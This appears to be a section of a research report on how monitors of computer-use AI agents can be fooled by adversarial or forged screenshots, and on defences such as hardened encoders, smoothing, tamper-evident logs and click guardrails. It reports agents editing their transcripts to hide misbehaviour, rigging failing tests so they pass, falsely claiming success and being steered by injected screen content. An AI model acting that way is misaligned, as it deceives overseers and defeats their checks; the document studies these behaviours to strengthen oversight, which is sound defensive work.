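The choice of encoder greatly affects how well a model resists attack. Malik and colleagues built versions of LLaVA with different encoders and attacked them with full access to their parameters. The table shows accuracy on 500 questions about text in photographs, the test closest to reading a screen. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255, and any wrong answer counted as a successful attack.

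| Encoder | No attack | Single attack | Stronger combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary training | 42.9% | 6.5% | 0% |
| FARE, CLIP hardened afterwards | 31.0% | 11.1% | 5.7% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, hardened from the start | 39.0% | 19.5% | 16.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H, a larger version | 42.3% | 21.6% | 17.8% |

Hardening CLIP after its original training reduced its ability to read text by more than a quarter. The larger encoder, trained on attacked images and their captions at web scale, lost almost none of that ability, but the strongest attack still cut the number of questions it answered correctly by more than half. An agent would rarely have the access these attackers had, so a hardened monitor would probably do better in practice.

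Adversarial training can also make a model worse. When Malik and colleagues trained the rest of LLaVA on attacked images but kept ordinary CLIP as its encoder, average accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the combined attack stayed at zero. The language model presumably couldn't recover information that the encoder had already garbled. When the same training started from AdvXLCLIP-L, it raised accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2% and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 2.5 points.

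Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, looked for the source of the protection by replacing parts of ordinary CLIP, one after another, with the matching parts of a hardened version. On one set of photographs, replacing only the first layer raised accuracy under attack from zero to 55.0%. That layer had learned to suppress fine detail, so a hardened encoder works partly like a built-in blur filter. This may be why FARE lost so much more accuracy on text than on general questions about pictures, where it fell only from 56.3% to 52.4%.

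Nie and colleagues then left CLIP's parameters unchanged, added a mild blur, and inserted a fixed signal after the first attention step to make the model less sensitive to edges and textures. Averaged over 16 collections of images, the results were:

| Version of CLIP | No attack | Attack of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.8% | 0% |
| Three hardened versions | 49.6–56.3% | 48.2–52.8% |
| Blur and fixed signal | 67.0% | 57.2% |

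That is a much better tradeoff, but these tests measure image classification, so they don't show whether such a model could still read row 212. The protection also depends on setting the method up for a large enough attack. In a test on LLaVA with changes of up to 16/255, the method raised correct descriptions from 21.3% to 38.7% when set up for changes of up to 4/255, and to 85.3% when set up for 16/255.

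A company that rents a closed model as its monitor can't do any of this itself. It has to rely on the provider or use an open model that may be weaker at the rest of the monitoring.

### A guarantee for small changes

Filters and adversarial training come without proof that a stronger attack won't succeed, and researchers have broken many such defences. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a guarantee instead. Their method adds fresh random noise to many copies of a picture, has the model classify each copy, and returns the most common answer. No change smaller than a distance R can alter that answer, where

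R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here σ is the typical size of the noise, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. On a noisy copy, the winning answer has a probability of at least pA and the runner-up at most pB. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose σ is 0.25, and 90% of noisy copies get one answer and 10% the other:

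- Guaranteed distance: 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32.
- Distance when an attacker changes all 150,528 values of a small image by 8/255: √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2.

The attack is 38 times the size that the guarantee covers. The guaranteed distance of 0.32 covers changes of 8 steps to only about 104 colour values, or some 35 pixels. Covering the whole attack with the same vote would require noise of σ = 9.5, more than nine times the difference between black and white, which would leave nothing in the picture visible.

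Better technology can't fully close this gap for a monitor that reads small text, because the right verdict sometimes depends on a handful of pixels. Turning six pixels from black to white could change a small 8 into a 3, yet it is a distance of only about 4.2. A monitor with a guarantee out to 12.2 would have to give the same verdict on both digits.

Even modest guarantees reduce ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of pictures correctly, and on 49% its correct answer was also guaranteed to withstand any change up to a distance of 0.5. For a distance of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%.

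*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that answer in sentences. A second model sorts each answer into a category, such as harmful or harmless, and the method counts the answers in each category. With two categories, the guarantee holds as long as the sorting error rate is below 50%. The guaranteed distance with 100 noisy copies was about half that with 10,000.

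On four Nvidia A100 processors, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38. That may be acceptable for a single doubtful picture, but it would be very expensive for every screenshot of every run. Anthropic estimates that a thousand large screenshots cost $19 with Claude Opus 5.5, so making 100 copies of each would raise the cost to about $1,900.

### Several monitors

Using several different monitors could protect against a wider range of errors, including ordinary misreadings, if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose the company in the earlier example, with 10 harmful runs in 10,000, uses three monitors instead of one, and each still misses 20% of harmful runs and flags 5% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the outcome depends on how the company combines their results.

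| Rule for raising an alarm | Harmful runs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 20% | 500 |
| Any of the three flags the run | 0.8% | 1,425 |
| At least two of the three flag it | 10.4% | 72 |

Raising an alarm whenever any monitor flags a run catches nearly everything but almost triples the false alarms. A majority vote reduces both missed detections and false alarms. But if the three monitors always make the same mistakes, every rule gives the result in the first row and costs three times as much.

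Altered pictures can push monitors towards the second case. On the same 100 pairs, Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded on 81% with GPT-5.5, 85% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 92% with Claude Opus 4.8. The attack failed 42 times in total, so even if each failure was on a different pair, it fooled all three companies' models on at least 58 pairs. Its lower success rates on the larger set of 1,000 pairs still imply that it fooled all three on at least 29% of them. A majority vote among the models would have failed on all of those pairs.

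Models from one family are a particularly poor choice for a combined monitor. Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to alter pictures, which raised the average score given by the 32-billion version from 79.2 to 90.6 but barely affected GPT-5. Combining an open model with an unrelated closed one would have helped against that attack.

Ordinary errors are unlikely to be independent either. If a window covers the payroll sheet, no monitor that receives the screenshot can read what is underneath, whichever company trained it. Giving the monitors different frames or resolutions might reduce the overlap in their mistakes more than using different models would. None of these studies measured how often several monitors miss the same harmful run, and a company would need that number before relying on the table above.

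### Why a clean fake gets through

A cleanly drawn fake screenshot passes all of these defences because its pixels aren't anomalous. An agent can use ordinary graphics software to draw an imitation application window with the same flat colours and sharp letters as a real one. The false numbers in it stay legible after JPEG compression or re-encoding by a warden. Adversarial training may help the monitor read those numbers more reliably, randomized smoothing can guarantee a verdict that is stable but wrong, and three monitors may all reach the same wrong verdict.

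A careless fake can still contain visible errors, as when an agent in WeaveBench submitted plots without the viewer's menus. But to notice them, a monitor must know what the program looks like, and none of these methods adds that knowledge. The monitor could also read every digit of a carefully forged expenses sheet correctly and approve the run as a result.

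## Checking the picture against records the agent cannot edit

A monitor is more likely to detect a carefully forged picture if it knows where the picture came from and can compare it with evidence the agent could not alter.

### Who took the screenshot

The agents in WeaveBench took their own screenshots. A company can instead run the agent inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and have a program on the real computer capture the display. An agent that controls everything inside the virtual machine still can't reach that program or the pictures it stores.

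Security researchers designed similar systems to protect people from malicious software on their own computers. *vWitness* (2020) puts a checking program in a trusted virtual machine, separate from the untrusted one that runs the browser. The program compares screenshots of a web page with the website's own specification of the page. *vWitness* assumes that the hardware and the software separating the two virtual machines are sound. *IntegriScreen* (2020) describes a related system, Gyrus, which compares a program's outgoing network traffic with the text on the screen.

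The picture must also reach the monitor unchanged. Liu, He and colleagues showed in *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) that a compromised program between the screen and an agent's model could alter a screenshot so that a click on an apparently harmless button would land on a restricted one. If the log contains only the altered picture, the click looks correct. An auditor could discover the change only by comparing that picture with one saved directly from the display.

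Outside capture shows what was on the display at a given time, but not whether it was true. An agent that can run code in the virtual machine could display an imitation spreadsheet, and the capture program would record it. In WeaveBench, outside capture would have prevented agents from passing off saved plots as screenshots, but not from mislabelling real screenshots.

### What one screenshot can't settle

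Even an honest screenshot may leave out the fact that matters. Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, expresses this limit mathematically. If the outcome depends on something off screen, then among runs whose screens look the same,

Pr(monitor passes the run and the run is bad) = Pr(monitor passes the run) × Pr(the run is bad).

The monitor therefore does no better than chance at separating those runs. Suppose 10% of them include an unwanted change to the payroll sheet. A monitor that passes every run misses all of the bad ones. One that passes half the runs at random catches half of the bad ones but also rejects half of the good ones. A sharper image or a better model won't change this, so the monitor needs evidence other than the image.

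Abrich's software, CommitJIT, does so only at the few steps that save or send something. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of steps, independently, a run of 25 steps has a 72% chance of at least one. Checking only two of those steps reduces the chance to about 10%. The software can check a saved change in four ways, from weakest to strongest:

1. Look at the next screen for an error message or a confirmation number.
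2. Reopen the record and read the saved values.
3. Read the record from a separate session that can't make changes.
4. Query the database or file directly and compare it with its earlier state.

On 52 runs of hospital administration tasks, the share that ended in an unnoticed error or rule violation fell from 61.5% to 1.9%. But the software referred 45 of the runs to a person, and the share it correctly completed and approved without help fell from 38.5% to 11.5%. The trade-off was better on 20 tasks from OS-Harm, where unnoticed errors fell from 35% to 5% and successful completions stayed at 60%. Abrich works for the company that develops CommitJIT, and the tests are small, so the gains still need to be confirmed in larger, independent tests.

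How well the check works also depends on where the monitor looks. In a smaller hospital test, reloading a single browser tab reduced unnoticed errors but made the software reject five correct runs that involved several tabs. Tracking records across the tabs more than made up for those rejections. The next table shows what different records could add in the expenses example.

| Record | What it could show | Main weakness |
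|---|---|---|
| Saved spreadsheet, read directly | Changes to the payroll sheet, and whether a total is a formula or a typed number | A made-up travel claim is still in the file and may look normal |
| Bank's list of transactions | Whether the employee paid for the trip | It may not say what the payment was for |
| Interface structure | The names of the buttons and fields behind the pixels | The page's author can write misleading names |
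| Commands and network requests, logged from outside | Whether the agent sent the payroll sheet to someone | The log may not reveal the purpose of an ordinary-looking request |

Interface structure is the least independent of these records. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) compared screenshots with the underlying structure of web pages to catch adverts disguised as cookie notices. The comparison caught one kind of advert but missed another, because the advertiser also controlled how the advert appeared in the page's structure. An agent that can run code in the browser could change that structure too.

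### A log that the agent can rewrite

*Truthgate* shows why it matters where a log is kept. It runs eight scripted agents on a coding task. They follow fixed steps and have no AI model behind them. Two behave honestly and six misbehave. One of the six reads a planted password against instructions and tries to send it to someone. Another does the same, then edits the transcript on its own machine to hide what it did. A simple keyword search stands in for the judge.

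| What the judge read | Misbehaving agents caught |
|---|---|
| The agent's report, its test logs and its changes to the files | 2 of 6 |
| The transcript on the agent's machine | 5 of 6 |
| The surrounding system's own copy of the transcript | 6 of 6 |

The agent that rewrote its transcript fooled the judge that read the rewritten copy, but the same judge caught it when reading the system's copy. This demonstration doesn't measure how often real agents would rewrite their transcripts. In a pilot of 40 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could edit its own transcript and never did, which suggests a true rate below about 9% in that setting. But *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes a finding by the evaluation group METR that agents had successfully altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated from the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

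Truthgate's surrounding system also signs its log of the agent's actions with a secret key stored outside the agent's environment. The signature makes later tampering detectable. Removing four entries made the log fail verification, even when its index was changed to match. But in the demonstration, the signed log exposed no more misbehaviour than the system's unsigned copy, and a signature can't prove that nobody else had the key.

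A log of every step can also expose an action that leaves no trace at the end. In three runs, Sonnet changed a failing test so that it would pass, ran it, and then restored the original. The final files looked normal, and a screenshot taken after the run would not have shown the change either.

But the log still needs to be interpreted. A language-model judge caught all 55 cases in which Claude models cheated without following a script, while fixed rules applied to the outside record caught only 27. The judge could read the code and recognise when it gave a special answer for one test, which the rules often missed.

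Agents may also behave differently when they know they are being recorded. On 60 impossible tasks, adding "This session is recorded" to the instructions reduced the number on which Sonnet cheated from 22 to 6. A direct rule against special-casing the tests reduced it to 1, so the notice may have worked more as a reminder of the rules than as a threat of detection.

Truthgate didn't test screenshots, but the same reasoning applies to them. A monitor that relies on a screenshot folder the agent can overwrite is as vulnerable to tampering as the judge that read the editable transcript.

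### An alarm that ignores claims of success

An agent's own report is often the easiest evidence to obtain after a task. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such reports were on 361 desktop tasks. The agent scored above the human reference and fully completed 290 tasks. In 64 of the 71 failed runs, it claimed success at the end, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. *CURA* found no evidence of strategic deception, but anyone who relied on the reports would have missed most of the failures.

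CURA is an outside monitor that looks for signs of trouble while the agent works. It uses telemetry, the data that the surrounding software records about a run, such as the number of tokens the agent produces at each step. It also measures how unusual the screen changes are and searches the agent's written reasoning for phrases like "going in circles". It combines these signs into a risk score Sₜ for each step t and keeps a running total:

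Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5), with W₀ = 0.

The detector raises an alarm when its running total reaches a threshold. At one setting, the threshold was 16.97, so a run that scored 1.5 at every step would add 1 to the total each time and trigger the alarm at step 17. A run that always scored below 0.5 would never trigger it. A single strange step can therefore pass without an alarm, but a long series of them can trigger one.

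The researchers set the threshold using successful runs that they held back when fitting the monitor. The method guarantees, with 95% confidence, that no more than a chosen share of successful runs will cause an alarm. This holds only if future successful runs resemble the ones used for calibration. When the researchers gave the agent a stronger planning model, the false-alarm rate tripled at the old threshold. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many failures the monitor will catch.

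| Allowed false-alarm rate | Measured false-alarm rate | Failures caught | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

With a 10% limit, CURA caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications but none on media-player or document tasks. Agents on the media-player and document tasks tended to fail quickly and then confidently report success. A language model that looked for problems in a single screenshot did no better than guessing.

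An alarm like this can help decide which runs need closer attention. In one test, the alarm brought in a stronger model to supervise the agent. It went off on 38 of 70 previously failed tasks, and 23 of the 70 then succeeded. Rerunning all 70 with a stronger planner from the start also fixed 23.

CURA doesn't give the company a fully independent record, because the agent writes the reasoning and influences what appears on the screen. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that it would work against an agent trying to avoid detection. They also advise against training an agent against the monitor, since that could teach the agent to evade it.

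### Checking the click and the reason for it

A company can also check each click before the computer carries it out. The guardrail in *Visual Confused Deputy* runs outside the agent and compares a small picture of the spot the agent is about to click with reference pictures of permitted and restricted buttons. It separately compares the agent's stated reason for the click with descriptions of permitted and restricted actions. If either check finds a problem, the guardrail blocks the click. Together, the checks take about 14 milliseconds.

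Liu, He and colleagues tested the guardrail on 260 screenshots of professional software, simulating one correct click and three wrong clicks on each. The best version blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks and 11.2% of the correct ones. Its F1 score was 0.915, but blocking every click would have scored 0.857 because three-quarters of the clicks were wrong. If an agent made 30 correct clicks and the guardrail's errors were independent, it would have a 97% chance of blocking at least one of them.

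The two checks catch different problems. In 20 cases with plain buttons such as "Send", the picture check caught none of the harmful actions, because the buttons looked the same whether the agent was sending a weekly report or stolen passwords. The text check caught all of them. On 13 scenarios based on OS-Harm, the guardrail blocked all seven harmful actions and two of the six safe ones. Only one of the seven correct blocks came from detecting a mismatch between the agent's intention and its target. The other six involved buttons of a kind the guardrail treats as dangerous anyway.

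The text check depends on the agent explaining its actions honestly. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's written account can lead a visual judge to accept a failed run even when the screenshots and actions stay the same. The guardrail is partly protected against this because a reassuring explanation can't override a block from the picture check. But with a plain "Send" button, the explanation may be the only useful evidence.

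### Limiting what the screen can make an agent do

Another approach limits in advance what misleading text or images can do. In a design that Foerster and colleagues call CaMeL-NOVA, one model writes the whole plan before anything on the screen can influence it. The plan includes alternatives for different situations, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. A second model looks at the screen and answers questions written into the plan, but can't change the plan. An ordinary program then uses those answers to choose between the alternatives.

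An email containing an instruction to forward a file therefore can't add that action to the plan. The restriction greatly reduces performance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the computer, the system completed only 28% of 109 test tasks on the first attempt, and 57% when a success in any of five attempts counted. The plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, many of which the agent never used.

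A misleading picture can still send the agent down the wrong branch of its prepared plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, an advert that looks like a cookie notice might lead the second model to conclude that the agent should click on it. The plan already allows a click on a cookie notice, so the attacker doesn't need to add an action.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRA, a system that sets limits for each branch in advance, such as which websites the agent may contact and which values it may submit. COBRA then checks the web requests and tool calls that result from the agent's actions, so it doesn't have to infer from the picture what a click does. A set of 74 attacks in the benchmark succeeded 87.8% of the time against CaMeL-NOVA. COBRA blocked every attack in the benchmark,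 including these 74, and kept 97% of its performance on tasks without an attack.

COBRA can't check an action that produces no web request or tool call, such as an edit to a spreadsheet on the agent's own machine. The agent can also make an authorised request based on a false reading of the screen. Both designs assume that the planning model is trustworthy. An untrustworthy planner can include a step that damages the payroll sheet, though a monitor could read the plan before the run starts.

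A visual monitor could use a similar separation. One model would read the screenshot and answer fixed questions, and an ordinary program would use the answers to decide whether to raise an alarm. Text in the picture then couldn't give the program new instructions, but it could still lead the model to answer incorrectly.

### When the monitor takes its own picture

If the agent has produced a file, the company can copy it after the agent stops, open it on a clean machine and take new screenshots, so it may not need the agent's picture of the file. Truthgate does something similar with code. Its surrounding system shuts down the environment where the agent worked, copies the agent's files, then runs hidden tests on the copy in a fresh environment.

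For the expenses task, the monitor could enlarge row 212, display the formulas and open the payroll sheet, even if the agent had never shown it. A program could compare every cell with an earlier copy of the file. In OpenComputer, programs that checked an application's internal state agreed with people more often than a visual judge did. The monitor can still use pictures for questions that are hard to answer with a program.

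When the monitor opens the file on a clean machine, the new picture may differ from the agent's for innocent reasons, such as missing fonts or a different software version. A chart that uses live data may also change before the monitor opens it. If the file contains text meant to influence the monitor, that text will still be there. The new picture also doesn't show how the agent produced the file. WeaveBench's judge needed the trajectory to notice that an agent had edited a document directly instead of using the required panel.

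Some programs leave no file to reopen. For example, a game may keep its board only in memory, or a drawing may be unsaved. Some web applications draw everything on a canvas, an area of pixels with no separate labels for the buttons inside it. A remote desktop may supply only compressed video. Abrich's software marks checks that depend entirely on pixels as "visual only" and never counts them as verified.

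The information often still exists somewhere besides the screen. The monitor could have the drawing program save a copy, or read the game's memory with a tool the agent can't control. A company could also record the agent's keystrokes and clicks from outside and replay them in a clean copy of the game. In WeaveBench, a replay could have checked the puzzle game whose window had already closed. Replay works best if the company can restore the same starting state, timing and random choices, but Zingrillo and colleagues point out that a desktop environment generally can't be reproduced exactly.

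If the display is the only source, the company can capture it from outside at times the agent doesn't choose, and keep the frames before and after each important action. A person could review cases that are important enough. These measures make some deceptions harder, but the captured frames still aren't an independent record of the program's state.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Another kind of monitor examines the agent's activations, the numbers its language model computes as it works, which may contain information the model never writes down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic considers this monitoring increasingly urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without putting it into words.

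*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to translate a model's activations into readable text. One model describes the activations in words, and a second reconstructs the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention one.

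The training doesn't directly reward truthful or understandable descriptions, so the two models could develop a private code, as two image networks once did when they learned to hide photographs in maps. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they confirmed the audit findings with other methods.

Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey cautions in the December 2026 update that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. Most companies that rent a closed model also can't use them. Even an accurate reading of the agent's intentions wouldn't show whether the payroll sheet had changed, since an agent can overwrite the wrong cell by mistake.
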